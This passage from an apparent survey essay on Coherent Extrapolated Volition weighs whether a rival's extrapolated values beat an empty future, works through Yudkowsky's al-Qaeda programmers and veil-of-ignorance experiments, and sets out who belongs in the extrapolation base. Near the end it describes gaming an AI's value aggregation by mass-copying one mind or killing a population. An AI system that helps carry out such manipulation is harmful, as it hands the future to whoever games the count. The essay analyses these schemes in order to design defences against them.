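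He applies the same argument to a ruler who wants crowds of admirers or countries to conquer. An extremely specialised admirer might have little left in it that could suffer.

One commenter objected that Habryka applies this reasoning only to bad outcomes. If a ruler who wants submission would settle for simplified minds that cannot suffer, a ruler who wants company might settle for simplified minds that cannot be happy. Habryka's argument works only if people care about the full depth of other people's happiness but not of their submission. This is partly defensible, because parents want their children to be really happy and would feel cheated by an imitation, while a vain man might be satisfied with imitation applause. But this depends on the man, and the argument about the cow can't show what would satisfy him.

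Habryka considers it a stronger objection that some rulers might use their power to torture their enemies forever. He answers that such revenge would stay small in scale. A ruler who hates Bob could torment him and thousands of other enemies on the old Earth while the rest of the cosmos flourishes. To outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create vast numbers of new victims, such as trillions of copies of Bob, and would need the unusual belief that hurting the copies hurts Bob. Habryka accepts that some fanatics might ruin the future this way, but he thinks that people in highly competitive positions need largely intact minds to do their jobs.

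Habryka concedes that it still matters that something like CEV represents many people, partly because nobody should hand the future to whoever races hardest for it. He also regards Putin's extrapolated values as worse than his own, judged by his own standards. That judgment would vary a great deal between people, and a Ukrainian might reasonably rate Putin's future much lower than Habryka does. One commenter expected Putin to end Ukraine's independence immediately and noted how broadly Putin defines the traitors he hates, but doubted that any ruler with the whole cosmos available would stay interested in borders for long.

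### Whether cruelty would survive reflection

Thane Ruthenis, the commenter who currently prefers extinction to Putin's rule, thinks that many people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. Terrorising people may give them something that respect cannot. Others enjoy having a group it is acceptable to treat cruelly. In a future that suited such people, suffering would be the purpose, so better engineering would not remove it.

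Habryka replied that a ruler with such a taste might keep some victims around him but would be less likely to want more and more of them as his resources grew. He added that the ideal victim might be a mind that doesn't really suffer. He didn't think either argument was extremely strong, but he thought they were enough for more than 90% confidence in Putin's case. Another commenter thought Habryka was failing to imagine what cruelty feels like to cruel people. Someone who loves torture might find beauty and variety in it, as other people do in art, and might want to spread it beyond one planet, just as an art lover wants more paintings than already exist. Habryka agreed that an active preference for torture would be much harder to deal with than hatred of particular people, but he put the probability that Putin has it at about 3%.

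A sadist may want only the feeling that cruelty brings. One commenter distinguished two kinds of preference by asking whether a person would still want the thing if it stopped feeling good. People stop watching a film they don't enjoy, but parents go on caring for their children through long stretches they don't enjoy. If dominating others is like watching films, an AI could supply the feeling without any victims. Habryka was wary of this defence, although it supports his conclusion, because the same reasoning could reduce every preference to the pleasure of satisfying it. The commenter was also not confident enough in it to risk the world's future on it.

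Some cruelty rests on false beliefs, and more knowledge should remove it. Habryka expects very few people with intact minds to want to keep false beliefs that matter for the future. But Thane Ruthenis pointed out that a belief can disappear while the values it produced remain. A zealot may begin by wanting sinners in hell because God wants them there, and end with a picture of a just world in which sinners burn. Learning that there is no God would then not change what he wants. Another commenter went further and argued that a man with an obedient superintelligence becomes a kind of god himself, so he could keep the belief that a god permits hell and make it true.

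People could protect their hatred from reflection in a similar way. One commenter described a person who hates Bob so obsessively that no amount of pain is enough. Once Bob suffers as much as a mind can, the person can hurt him further only by making copies of him, and each copy brings only a moment's relief. Habryka thought this was a dysfunctional loop that a person would drop on reflection. The commenter agreed that some people would gladly give it up, but said others would realize that Bob would suffer less if they let go of their hatred. Because they want him to suffer, they would arrange their reflection so that they could never let go.

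This is a serious difficulty because it can arise even when the person is neither ignorant nor confused. Unlike Yudkowsky's Fred, a ruler who approves of his own hatred does not wish to outgrow it, so the procedure has no such wish to extrapolate. Evidence of what Putin thinks of his own cruelty would therefore matter most, more than evidence of its extent, but nobody in the debate had much of it.

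The order in which someone gains knowledge and power may matter too. A participant in the May debate imagined Hitler with godlike powers. If he first learns enough economics and sociology, he finds that the Jews did not cause what he blamed on them, and he loses his reason for hating them. If he first gains the power to alter his own mind, he may worry that learning will change his values and make his hatred permanent before he learns anything. One reply was that Hitler hated Jews because of what he believed about them, so he would gain nothing by preserving the hatred. Another was that CEV considers all the paths a person might take and acts only where they agree. The second reply follows Yudkowsky's design, but it depends on the AI using that design, and a ruler who gives the orders himself might not choose it.

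The participants also disagreed about how common lasting cruelty is. Habryka had been disappointed by the research on psychopathy each time he looked into it, and thought that writers on the subject were too eager to find thoroughly evil people. He said psychopathy is probably a matter of degree, like most things in biology. Steven Byrnes replied that this is no reason for optimism, since people's feelings toward others can range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in their pain. Another commenter pointed to criminal cases in which offenders who had tormented children told one another how much they enjoyed it. Habryka suspected that a closer look would reveal other motives, but he had not examined the cases.

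They had a similar argument about fanatics. An essay that some commenters admired counted more than 500 million people as fanatics, mainly because they supported violence in the service of an ideology. Habryka objected that the essay described fanatics as people who cannot change their minds, and he thought the number of such people was at least a thousand times lower. Most believers soften when those around them stop agreeing. A commenter replied that their views can last as long as the surrounding community does. This reply is especially strong for a ruler with a superintelligence, who could choose who surrounds him.

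### Indifference, waste and a refusal to reflect

A ruler could cause a disaster through indifference alone. One commenter worried less about sadists than about someone who stays indifferent to the suffering of some group, as most people are today. Habryka asked why such a ruler would create large numbers of beings he doesn't care about. The commenter suggested food, computation, and a love of authentic wild nature, including its hungry and injured animals. The argument about the ideal cow doesn't apply to the last example, because a person who wants real wilderness will not accept a redesigned version without pain. Slight concern for the animals may not outweigh that wish.

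A ruler who cares even a little about the people who already exist might leave them well off. Today's dictators need most of their subjects to be at least fairly healthy and able to work, but a ruler with AI workers would not need them at all. A commenter who raised this problem still expected Putin to care slightly about ethnic Russians, which would make them fantastically rich in such a wealthy economy, but would not have said the same of every world leader. Habryka thinks there are quite likely people who care nothing for some others, but not people who care nothing for anyone. A ruler might therefore still neglect the people he doesn't care about.

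A selfish ruler could also waste most of what he controls. Thane Ruthenis imagined one who hoards nearly all the resources within reach to prolong his own life, and keeps a small community whose members live and die as he pleases. This undermines the argument that cruelty would stay small, because the good part of the future would be just as small. If the ruler torments a thousand people, it matters enormously whether a thousand others flourish or a thousand trillion. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, which would eventually fill the cosmos. He accepted that some people might want only to live out their lives in peace and die, and hoped they would leave the rest to someone who cared about it.

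All of this assumes that the ruler reflects. Zach Stein-Perlman, who said he had no strong view, raised the possibility that Putin very probably would not, even with a superintelligence that obeyed him. People dislike changing their minds, and they may ignore advice that sounds strange or implies that they have behaved badly. Habryka found it hard to imagine Putin going centuries without reflecting, since he would have to work to stay the same for that long. Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, probably doesn't want to die, and would be unlikely to start wishing he were stupider.

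Another commenter replied that Putin could become far more intelligent without questioning his values. Preserving them might even be rational, since a person who changes his values is less likely to get what he wants now. This is a better objection than imagining a ruler who never learns anything, and Habryka's points about intelligence don't answer it. Habryka accepted that in most situations where someone like Putin gained such power, the outcome would be much dumber than Putin's extrapolated volition. He said he was not writing about those situations, so his essay is more reassuring about extrapolating Putin's values than about obeying him.

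No one can check Habryka's conclusion by running the extrapolation either, because the extrapolation has no agreed definition. One commenter asked whether he would accept an equally vague proposal for making an AI safe, given that the stakes are just as high. Habryka admitted that he did not find his own argument very reassuring. He added that a mistake in either direction could be enormous, so neither choice is obviously the cautious one. He is right, so a sceptic who would accept extinction to avoid Putin needs an argument as good as the one they are asking for.

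### How different human values may be

Habryka fears Putin much less than he fears an AI with inhuman values. His view depends on people resembling one another in ways that such an AI would not resemble them. The usual fear about AI is that even slightly different values could lead to a future we would find worthless, because a powerful AI would pursue them to extremes. Carlsmith has asked whether human values would diverge from one another in the same way. If a small difference in an AI's values is enough to ruin the future, Habryka's view needs an explanation of why a small difference in Putin's values is not.

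Suppose the only good things are friendship and beauty, and a ruler divides a fixed stock of resources between them. The rival gives friendship a weight of 0.6 and beauty 0.4, while the judge reverses these weights.

- If each good is worth exactly as much as the resources that go into it, the rival spends everything on friendship. The judge values this at 0.4, compared with 0.6 for a future devoted to beauty, so the rival achieves two-thirds of what the judge could have had.
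- If returns diminish, so that the worth of each good rises with the square root of the resources, the rival spends about 69% on friendship and 31% on beauty. The judge then gets about 92% of the best possible value.
- If the judge thinks a future without any beauty is worthless and the rival doesn't care about beauty at all, the rival's future is worth no more to the judge than an empty one.

Weighting the same values differently is thus fairly harmless compared with lacking one of them. This supports Habryka's argument, because nearly all humans value the things he lists (friends, love, beauty, stories) to some degree, while an AI might value none of them. The support is weaker if the rival also values something the judge finds terrible, such as other people's humiliation.

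Yudkowsky once wrote about the "psychological unity of humankind", the idea that people share basic mental machinery. A commenter thought he now seemed to disavow it and probably expected some people's extrapolated volition to be nothingness, because they hate suffering so much more than they like flourishing. Another commenter explained how evolution can keep different kinds of people in one species. Psychopaths may do well while they are rare, because few people recognise them, and badly once they are common, because everyone learns to look out for them. Evolution can also give everyone the same switch, which experience sets differently in different people. Neither mechanism shows that anyone's differences would survive extrapolation, but shared ancestry does not guarantee that they would disappear.

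One commenter suggested that how good a person is now may matter less than whether their mind is typical in certain respects, free of severe trauma and not committed to some extreme spirituality. On this view, a corrupt but otherwise ordinary official might be a safer choice than a saintly ascetic who thinks existence is a mistake.

### The break-even probability

The arguments so far concern how likely a terrible outcome is, but whether to prefer a rival to an empty future also depends on how terrible that outcome would be. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risks" for risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Suppose a rival's future would either turn out well or contain suffering of this kind.

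On the earlier scale, the judge's own extrapolated volition is worth 1 and an empty future 0. Let the rival's future be worth 0.5 if it turns out well, and −h if it turns out terribly, which happens with probability q. Its expected value is 0.5(1 − q) − hq. This is better than an empty future when

q < 0.5 / (0.5 + h).

If the terrible future is as bad as the judge's own future is good, h is 1 and the judge should accept the rival if q is below 33%. If the terrible future is ten times as bad, the limit falls to 4.8%. The limit also depends on how good the rival's future would be if all went well, which was 0.9 for Anna and 0.2 for Boris.

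| Value of the rival's good outcome | Limit on q if h = 1 | If h = 10 | If h = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (Anna) | 47% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 (Boris) | 17% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Habryka gives two probabilities that bear on q, though neither is quite q itself. He gives a 3% chance that Putin has an active taste for torture. His confidence of more than 90% leaves up to 10% for everything that could go wrong, including futures that are merely wasted. Suppose Putin's future has a 90% chance of being good, a 3% chance of being terrible and a 7% chance of being worth nothing. If a good outcome is worth 0.5, the expected value is 0.45 − 0.03h, which is positive as long as h is below 15. If the whole 10% were terrible, h would have to be below 4.5. A judge who sets h high enough could therefore accept all of Habryka's probabilities and still reject his conclusion.

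Participants in the May debate offered other guesses, none of them based on measurements. One thought that between 5% and 50% of people would still value other people's suffering for its own sake after extrapolation, and that such people were more common among the powerful. Another thought that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and put the risk at about 10% for someone who had gained great power. A third thought that fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale. If a good outcome is worth 0.5, the judge can accept a q of 5% if h is below 9.5, a q of 10% if h is below 4.5, and a q of 50% only if h is below 0.5.

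The disagreement about h is at least as deep, and more facts about Putin would not resolve it. One commenter would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows, though they were less sure when the paradise was for people who already exist. Habryka asked another commenter with a similar view whether they would refuse a wonderful life because it contained a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years, or about one part in three trillion. The commenter answered that the comparison rests on three assumptions: that endless torture differs from a series of isolated moments only in length, that goods and harms add up across the times in a life, and that they add up across different people. Many people would reject the third, since one person's happiness doesn't compensate somebody else for being tortured.

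This also affects what counts as a terrible outcome. Habryka treats a flourishing cosmos in which Bob suffers forever on the old Earth as a good future with a flaw. A judge who thinks Bob's torture outweighs everything else must count that future as terrible. For that judge, q includes the chance that Putin would take revenge on anyone at all, so both q and h are larger.

Even a judge who prefers Putin's future to an empty one may have reason to risk an empty future for a chance at their own. With the 90%, 3% and 7% chances above and h at 10, Putin's future is worth 0.15, while a one-in-five chance of the judge's own future, with an empty one otherwise, is worth 0.2. If h is only 1, Putin's future is worth 0.42, and the judge should refuse any gamble that offers less than a 42% chance of their own. Habryka's advice not to risk an empty future to stop a rival therefore holds only if the rival's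 future is a good deal better than an empty one.

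## Choosing a rule without knowing who will build the AI

A judge who would risk an empty future to stop a rival must expect the rival to reason the same way. Both might do better under a rule that each would accept no matter which of them built the AI. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky looked for such a rule by imagining that the builders belonged to al-Qaeda.

### The al-Qaeda programmers

People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His first answer was that the AI would cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. Any team that can't give an AI the goal it intends will get something equally pointless. He worried more about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, who were far more likely to build an AI first.

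He then supposed that the terrorists had solved the technical problem. People able to do that would have to check their work, avoid tempting fallacies and know a lot of science, so he also gave them moral caution and a sense of history. In his scenario, they keep the rest of al-Qaeda's morality and would still destroy Israel and the United States. They are nice people by their own standards, and they fear that a mistake of their own will ruin a future in which Islam spreads across the galaxies.

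One of them suggests a thought experiment. If an atheist American Jew were writing the superintelligence, what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam? The team should follow that advice too, since its members are also sinners. His colleagues raise difficulties:

- One would tell the atheist to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. But he would never take this advice, and he might misread the book if he did. They need advice general enough to rescue people from deep errors that they don't know they are making.
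- He also needs a reason to listen to them. The best one they can offer is that he would want them to follow the same advice.
- Another objects that such a man would only build an AI to crush Islam. The reply is that they have to imagine an exceptionally careful atheist, because a careless one would fill the solar system with American music videos.

Yudkowsky does the same from his side, asking what he would tell terrorists who honestly wanted to avoid a disaster and following that advice himself. He thinks they would first tell him not to trust his present self and to have the AI follow his extrapolated volition instead. They would still fear that his errors had shaped him too deeply, so they would want other people in the extrapolation base. Since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, they would tell him to include the whole world.

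They would also have views on how far to extrapolate. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would want the AI to go at least as far as medium distance, where people agree after long education and argument. They think everyone will have accepted Islam by then. Neither side has a firm opinion about long distance, where the results would make no sense to anyone alive now, so both leave that decision to people's medium-distance volitions.

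The same test rules out some things Yudkowsky might have liked to do. The terrorists would object sharply if he wrote his own Bill of Rights into the AI, so he leaves it out. He would tell them not to check that humanity had ended up Muslim, so he shouldn't check that it had ended up agreeing with him. He is a little less worried about terrorists who choose wise men to lead the world, which he says might turn out all right as long as the AI extrapolated the wise men.

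The two main pieces of advice, to extrapolate and to include everyone, have different justifications. A builder who suspects he is wrong about something has his own reasons to extrapolate his volition. Including everyone else mainly protects the adviser, who doesn't trust the builder even after extrapolation. To accept the advice to include everyone, the builder has to doubt that his own extrapolated volition is good enough, or care about following a rule he would want his enemies to follow.

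### Dennis and the rule about names

Dennis, another character Yudkowsky invented, thinks it would be fair for him to own the world, and complains that CEV is unfair because it doesn't give him the world. Yudkowsky asks everyone else whether he should listen to Dennis. They can't ask for the world for themselves, because Yudkowsky will delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. Even a completely selfish adviser would then tell him to ignore people like Dennis, since a world that Dennis owns is no use to anyone else.

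This rule excludes Dennis's proposal, but someone could get around it by describing himself instead of giving his name, for example by asking the AI to obey the tallest man in Perth. Respectable principles that name no one can also suit the people who propose them. A reader of Arbital's page gave several examples. Someone rich might want to weight people by their present influence, someone old-fashioned might include everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children might include future generations.

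Arbital describes equal weight for everyone alive as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without discussion because it stands out. The reader thought none of the options stood out enough to end the argument. If someone unexpectedly became dictator of the world and wanted to be fair, people could reasonably object whether he shared everything out equally or left everything as it was. This is a fair criticism of the claim that one option is obvious, but it doesn't help Dennis, because every option on the reader's list gives weight to a great many people.

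### Agreeing on a method but not on an answer

Arbital's own argument doesn't need a rule about names. In it, Alice has to persuade Carol to prefer Alice's extrapolated volition to Bob's. Nobody has computed either volition yet, so Bob can make any argument for his that Alice makes for hers. Arbital therefore suggests that the three of them agree now on what later builders should do, and set up commitments or checks to hold them to it.

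It compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan believes it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is a million times smaller. Neither wants the AI to use the other's figure or one in between. But they could agree to have the AI weigh the evidence using probability theory and a preference for simple explanations, even though each expects a different answer. They will find it easier to agree before the AI has given its answer.

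The comparison is weaker for values. An electron has the same mass whoever measures it, but the result of extrapolating values may depend on whose values are used. If the AI rules against Nannikan, he learns that he was wrong, but a ruling against the terrorists may show them only that most people would never have agreed with them.

Each side may therefore accept the method only because it expects to win. Suppose each side values the future it prefers at 1 and the other side's at 0.3, and each is 90% sure that reflection would lead humanity to adopt its view. Each then values the agreement at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. They can't both be right, and the losing side will get a future it values at only 0.3.

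Yudkowsky saw this danger. If someone had to inspect the AI's plans before switching it on, he would advise the terrorists to set up many safeguards. He wants them to keep believing that Islam will triumph, rather than discover that everyone will end up an atheist, so that they aren't tempted to meddle. This makes the agreement rather fragile, since it may last only until the losing side learns that it has lost.

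*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) later retold the story without this difficulty. In its version, religious fundamentalists and an atheist each look for arguments to stop the other side from tilting the AI toward its preferred future. The two sides accept each other's arguments and discover that they agree on a single CEV of humankind.

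In the original, the two sides never talk, and each only imagines what the other would advise. They agree on a method but expect opposite results from it. Yudkowsky then asks whether projects with enough moral caution would have anything left to fight over, and says he doesn't know. He thinks such projects could agree that they didn't know, and agree not to care for as long as they remained uncertain.

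The difference matters because Leibo and colleagues use the story to illustrate their main complaint about CEV, which is that it assumes extrapolation would remove every moral disagreement. They prefer to think of a society as people who may disagree fundamentally but can settle their conflicts through laws, courts and other means. The original story is closer to this view than they suggest, because its characters disagree about nearly everything and still accept a common procedure.

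The complaint in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) is stronger against the next step. The paper also classes CEV among proposals that hope people's views will converge, and it doubts that evidence and reason alone could persuade everyone of one moral theory. If deep disagreements remain, CEV won't act on them, and both sides may have accepted a procedure that does very little.

### Rawls and Harsanyi

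Yudkowsky's test resembles the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment by John Rawls in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* lists what the veil hides, including people's status, race, gender, assets, abilities and psychological dispositions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) proposed choosing principles for AI this way. His veil also hides people's moral beliefs, so that nobody can impose their own.

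A veil this thick solves the problem of tailored principles, because nobody behind it knows whether they are rich or have children. But people must also set aside much more, including their faith. A devout programmer might say that his faith is the most important thing he knows, and that he has no reason to respect a choice he would make without it. By contrast, the terrorists in the story keep their faith and know that they are the builders. They only have to find advice that an unbeliever would take.

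Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi disagreed about what people behind the veil would choose. Rawls thought they would use a rule called maximin, which compares the worst position under each option and picks the option where that position is best. He expected them to adopt principles that allow social and economic inequalities only if these are "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). Harsanyi expected them to choose the option with the highest total, and therefore the highest average, which is also the best expected result for someone with an equal chance of ending up in each position.

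Suppose two sides each value their own extrapolated volition at 1, the other's at 0.3, and a joint process, in which the AI extrapolates everyone's volition, at 0.8. If the winner extrapolates only its own, the worst position is worth 0.3 and the average is 0.65. Rawls's rule, which compares worst positions, and Harsanyi's, which compares averages, both favor the joint process. If the joint process were worth only 0.6, Rawls's rule would still favor it, but Harsanyi's would favor having the winner extrapolate only its own volition.

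### How confident a builder can be and still agree

Real builders have some idea of who is ahead. Let p be a builder's chance of being the one who builds the AI. If the winner extrapolates only itself, the builder can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7p.

The joint process is worth 0.8, so the builder prefers it when p, the builder's chance of winning, is below 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%. The rival has the same threshold, so both prefer the joint process when each has between a 29% and a 71% chance of winning. A leader who is 90% sure of winning expects 0.93 without an agreement, and so turns down the joint process.

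More generally, if the joint process is worth J and the rival's future is worth r, the threshold is (J − r) / (1 − r). This formula gives some unexpected results for Anna, Boris and Clara, the three judges from earlier, if each faces a rival who assigns the same J to the joint process and the same r to the judge's future.

| Judge | Rival's | Everyone's | Prefers the joint process below | Both sides prefer it |
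|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.3 | 0.8 | 71% | From 29% to 71% |
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.95 | 50% | Never |
| Boris | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% | Never |
| Clara | −2 | 0.4 | 80% | From 20% to 80% |

Of the three, Clara thinks worst of her rival, and she would accept the joint process over the widest range of odds. She likes everyone's future less than Anna and Boris do, but losing would be so bad for her that she would give up a lot to avoid it. Anna and Boris would at best be indifferent to the joint process at even odds. This matters little to Anna because she loses at most 0.05 by agreeing, but Boris could lose 0.4.

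The thresholds apply to each side's own estimate of its chances, and both sides can be too optimistic. In the example, two sides that each think they have a 60% chance of winning would still agree, even though their estimates add up to 120%. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, both refuse, and at least one is making a mistake by its own standards.

Even if both sides want an agreement, the winner will want to break it. A builder who has won gets 1 by extrapolating only its own values and 0.8 by keeping the agreement. Suppose each side is equally likely to win and decides privately what it will do if it does. The table gives the value of each combination to the builder.

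| | Rival would include everyone | Rival would include only itself |
|---|---|---|
| Builder would include everyone | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Builder would include only itself | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The builder does better by planning to break the agreement, whatever the rival plans. But if both sides do this, each gets 0.65 instead of the 0.8 they could have had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Yudkowsky writes that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in one. Less altruistic builders would need someone to enforce the agreement, or good evidence that the rival will choose as they do, and rivals who are already racing may have neither.

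### Is there really a veil?

One critic in an online debate about CEV was unconvinced by the al-Qaeda argument, arguing that no such veil of ignorance exists. The critic would rather have al-Qaeda programmers extrapolate all of humanity than a group they chose, but saw no reason to follow the same rule. In the critic's view, anyone can judge that al-Qaeda's group is worse than humanity as a whole and that some other group, such as Nobel laureates, is better.

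The critic also thought it was a strange argument for Yudkowsky to use, because Yudkowsky had argued against the economist Robin Hanson's view that people who disagree about a fact should act as if they didn't know which of them was wrong. Another participant replied that an AI's builder really is ignorant about parts of his own morality, so this veil of ignorance, unlike Rawls's, is real. The reply is correct, but it supports extrapolating the builder more than it supports extrapolating everyone. The critic's own position is also open to objection, since al-Qaeda could use the same words to justify choosing its own wise men.

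Real fanatics might never begin the exercise, because someone who regards doubt as a sin would not want to look for his own errors with the help of an imaginary atheist. The programmers in the story have nearly every intellectual virtue, and Yudkowsky says he is imagining extraordinary terrorists.

Such a person might also reject the method. Leibo and colleagues argue that communities differ in what they accept as good reasoning, and that many refuse to base decisions on long chains of hypothetical steps, partly because such chains can hide self-serving motives. The two sides might also interpret "knowing more" differently, the believer as understanding revelation better and the atheist as knowing more science. They would have to argue about religion again to settle this before building anything.

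The story is therefore more useful as a test of a careful builder's plans than as a prediction about terrorists. A builder can ask whether he would be content for an enemy to use the same rule, and change the rule if he wouldn't. But a builder who follows that rule does badly if the enemy won't do the same. In the example, he ends up with 0.55, the lowest figure in the table.

### Experiments with a veil

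Researchers can create a real veil of ignorance on a small scale by not telling people which position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to study how people choose a principle for an AI. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom through an online platform and kept 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

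Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for a bonus of up to £1.50. Some fields had many more trees than others, and an AI assistant could add to the players' harvests. The participant chose between two principles for the assistant, which would either collect as many trees as possible by helping players who already had the best fields, or help those who started out worst off. Some participants learned which field they had before choosing, and the rest learned only afterwards. The other three players were bots, though in four of the five studies participants believed they were people.

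| Study | Recruited | Version | Effect of the veil: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic task | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the basic task | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time computer game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

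An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely than informed participants to choose to help the worst off. For example, if half of the informed participants had chosen this, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did. The second and third studies give the most reliable estimates, because the smaller studies have very wide intervals. The fifth study suggests that the wording contributed to the effect. Its participants saw charts of who would get what, but no sentence about helping "the players who are most disadvantaged".

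Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice once they knew their position. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle the participant would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, among participants who had benefited from helping the worst off and would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching, the figures were 29% and 33%.

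This is some evidence about whether a builder would keep a fair rule after winning, but the comparison overstates the veil's effect. Informed participants with poor fields had a selfish reason to choose help for the worst off, so unsurprisingly many dropped it when they got a better field. About a third of the veil group also dropped it, with no money at stake in the second round. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their choice.

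The researchers think the veil works mainly by making people consider fairness. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining a choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitude to risk and at most 2.5% for politics. One participant wrote, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." But people gave these explanations after choosing, and anyone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged is likely to mention fairness. In the fifth study, the veil made people mention fairness more often without significantly changing what they chose.

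Most people behind the veil chose as Rawls predicted, but they had only two principles to choose from. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had earlier offered 34 groups of five students four ways to distribute income, and told them the odds of landing in each of five income classes. The students could maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average with a limit on inequality. According to Weidinger and colleagues, Frohlich and his co-authors found support for combining a guaranteed minimum with maximisation, which differs from both Rawls's rule and Harsanyi's.

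Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the 2023 studies. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment for groups of AI agents, so it doesn't test how people choose. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing more principles and more countries, and note that veil experiments on other subjects have given fairly stable results across cultures.

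The harvesting game is also milder than the case Yudkowsky imagined. All the players wanted trees and differed only in how many they could reach, so nobody had to choose a principle that might help someone whose aims they hated.

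## Extrapolating everyone when most people may be selfish

A builder who includes everyone gives a say to all the people whose aims he hates, and they may far outnumber a single team of terrorists. If most people would still be selfish after reflection, an AI that carried out everyone's extrapolated volition could produce a future that the kinder minority found appalling. How bad that future could get depends partly on who is included, because beings without a say would probably be treated worst.

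### Who belongs in the extrapolation base

Arbital would count every human who is alive when the AI does the extrapolating. That includes newborn babies, tribes that have never heard of AI, and people whose bodies or brains are cryonically frozen, if reviving them ever becomes possible. It excludes animals, the dead, and any intelligent aliens.

Arbital includes powerless humans mostly out of fairness. It leaves the others out because they won't fight the project and humans' extrapolated volitions can add them later. It also warns that many beings elsewhere might have values as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose young eat other insects alive. That worry applies much less to dead humans, whom Arbital leaves out because including only living people is simpler. The living could still decide by a large majority to include someone like the physicist Leo Szilard.

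Infants are hard to include because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. An AI that worked only from what it found in the child's mind might produce what Yudkowsky calls a "super-infant", with great abilities but an infant's concerns. He expects that most people, once extrapolated, would want children to grow up into ordinary humans first, though he doesn't insist on it. The infant's extrapolated volition would then depend heavily on how adults think an infant should develop. But if the AI may imagine an upbringing for a mind that hasn't had one, it is less obvious why it shouldn't do the same for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky leaves the decision about chimpanzees to the majority, which could vote to include them in the next round.

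In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating every being that can feel. Moret compares leaving out animals to extrapolating only men. Hardly anyone would accept leaving women out on the grounds that men might, after reflection, turn out to care a great deal about them. Moret also rejects extrapolating only humans for the sake of simplicity, because extrapolating one person would be simpler still. On fairness, Moret argues that people in the past could have excluded many powerless humans without feeling they were being unfair.

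These are good replies to the claim that leaving out animals is fair, but practical difficulties remain. Animals vastly outnumber humans, so with equal weights the future might depend mainly on what an extrapolated fish would want, and nobody knows what that is. Moret admits that the same is true of squirrels, but expects that animals in danger of suffering would vote to prevent it. People who don't care about animals would also object to the proposal. Arbital argues that vegans should have to use some of their own influence to protect animals, because building the protection in would use other people's influence to give vegans what they want. Moret accepts that imposing the proposal despite such opposition could cause a backlash that left animals worse off.

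### Copying voters and killing them

People could also try to change who is in the base before the AI counts them. In a thought experiment from a 2010 online debate, a villain called Dr. Evil learns that an AI will extrapolate all of humanity in a week. He can scan his brain, so he decides to store a trillion working copies of it on a computer. The other eight billion people would then have less than 1% of the total weight. He can store only a few hundred separate copies, but a trillion nearly identical ones compress into little more space than one. He gives each copy a slightly different experience, in the hope that the AI will count it as a separate person.

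Participants in the debate and in later discussions suggested several defences, each with its own problem:

- The AI could give a mind less weight the more it resembles other minds. But ordinary people resemble one another too, so a tiny sect with strange ideas might end up with nearly as much influence as a large political party.
- It could weight minds by how much computing time they use. Copies in storage would then count for almost nothing, but anyone who could afford a faster computer would count for more.
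- It could use a list of people from an earlier date. Someone would have to choose the date, and groups that had grown since then would ask why their growth was any less legitimate than everyone else's.
- It could make a person and all their copies share one vote. This doesn't stop someone from generating new artificial people from scratch, and copies that have lived apart for decades may deserve votes of their own.

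An early list with shared votes would probably be enough for a single extrapolation, because nobody could add voters after the cutoff date. It would not be enough for a society that keeps voting. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their production or change the rule of one person, one vote. They would consider limiting the political power of illegal copies even if those copies mattered morally as much as anyone else.

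Killing people can change the result, just as copying them can. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines that one country spends its money on AI research and another spends its money on weapons. The first country builds an AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills the first country's entire population, and the AI follows the second country's values.

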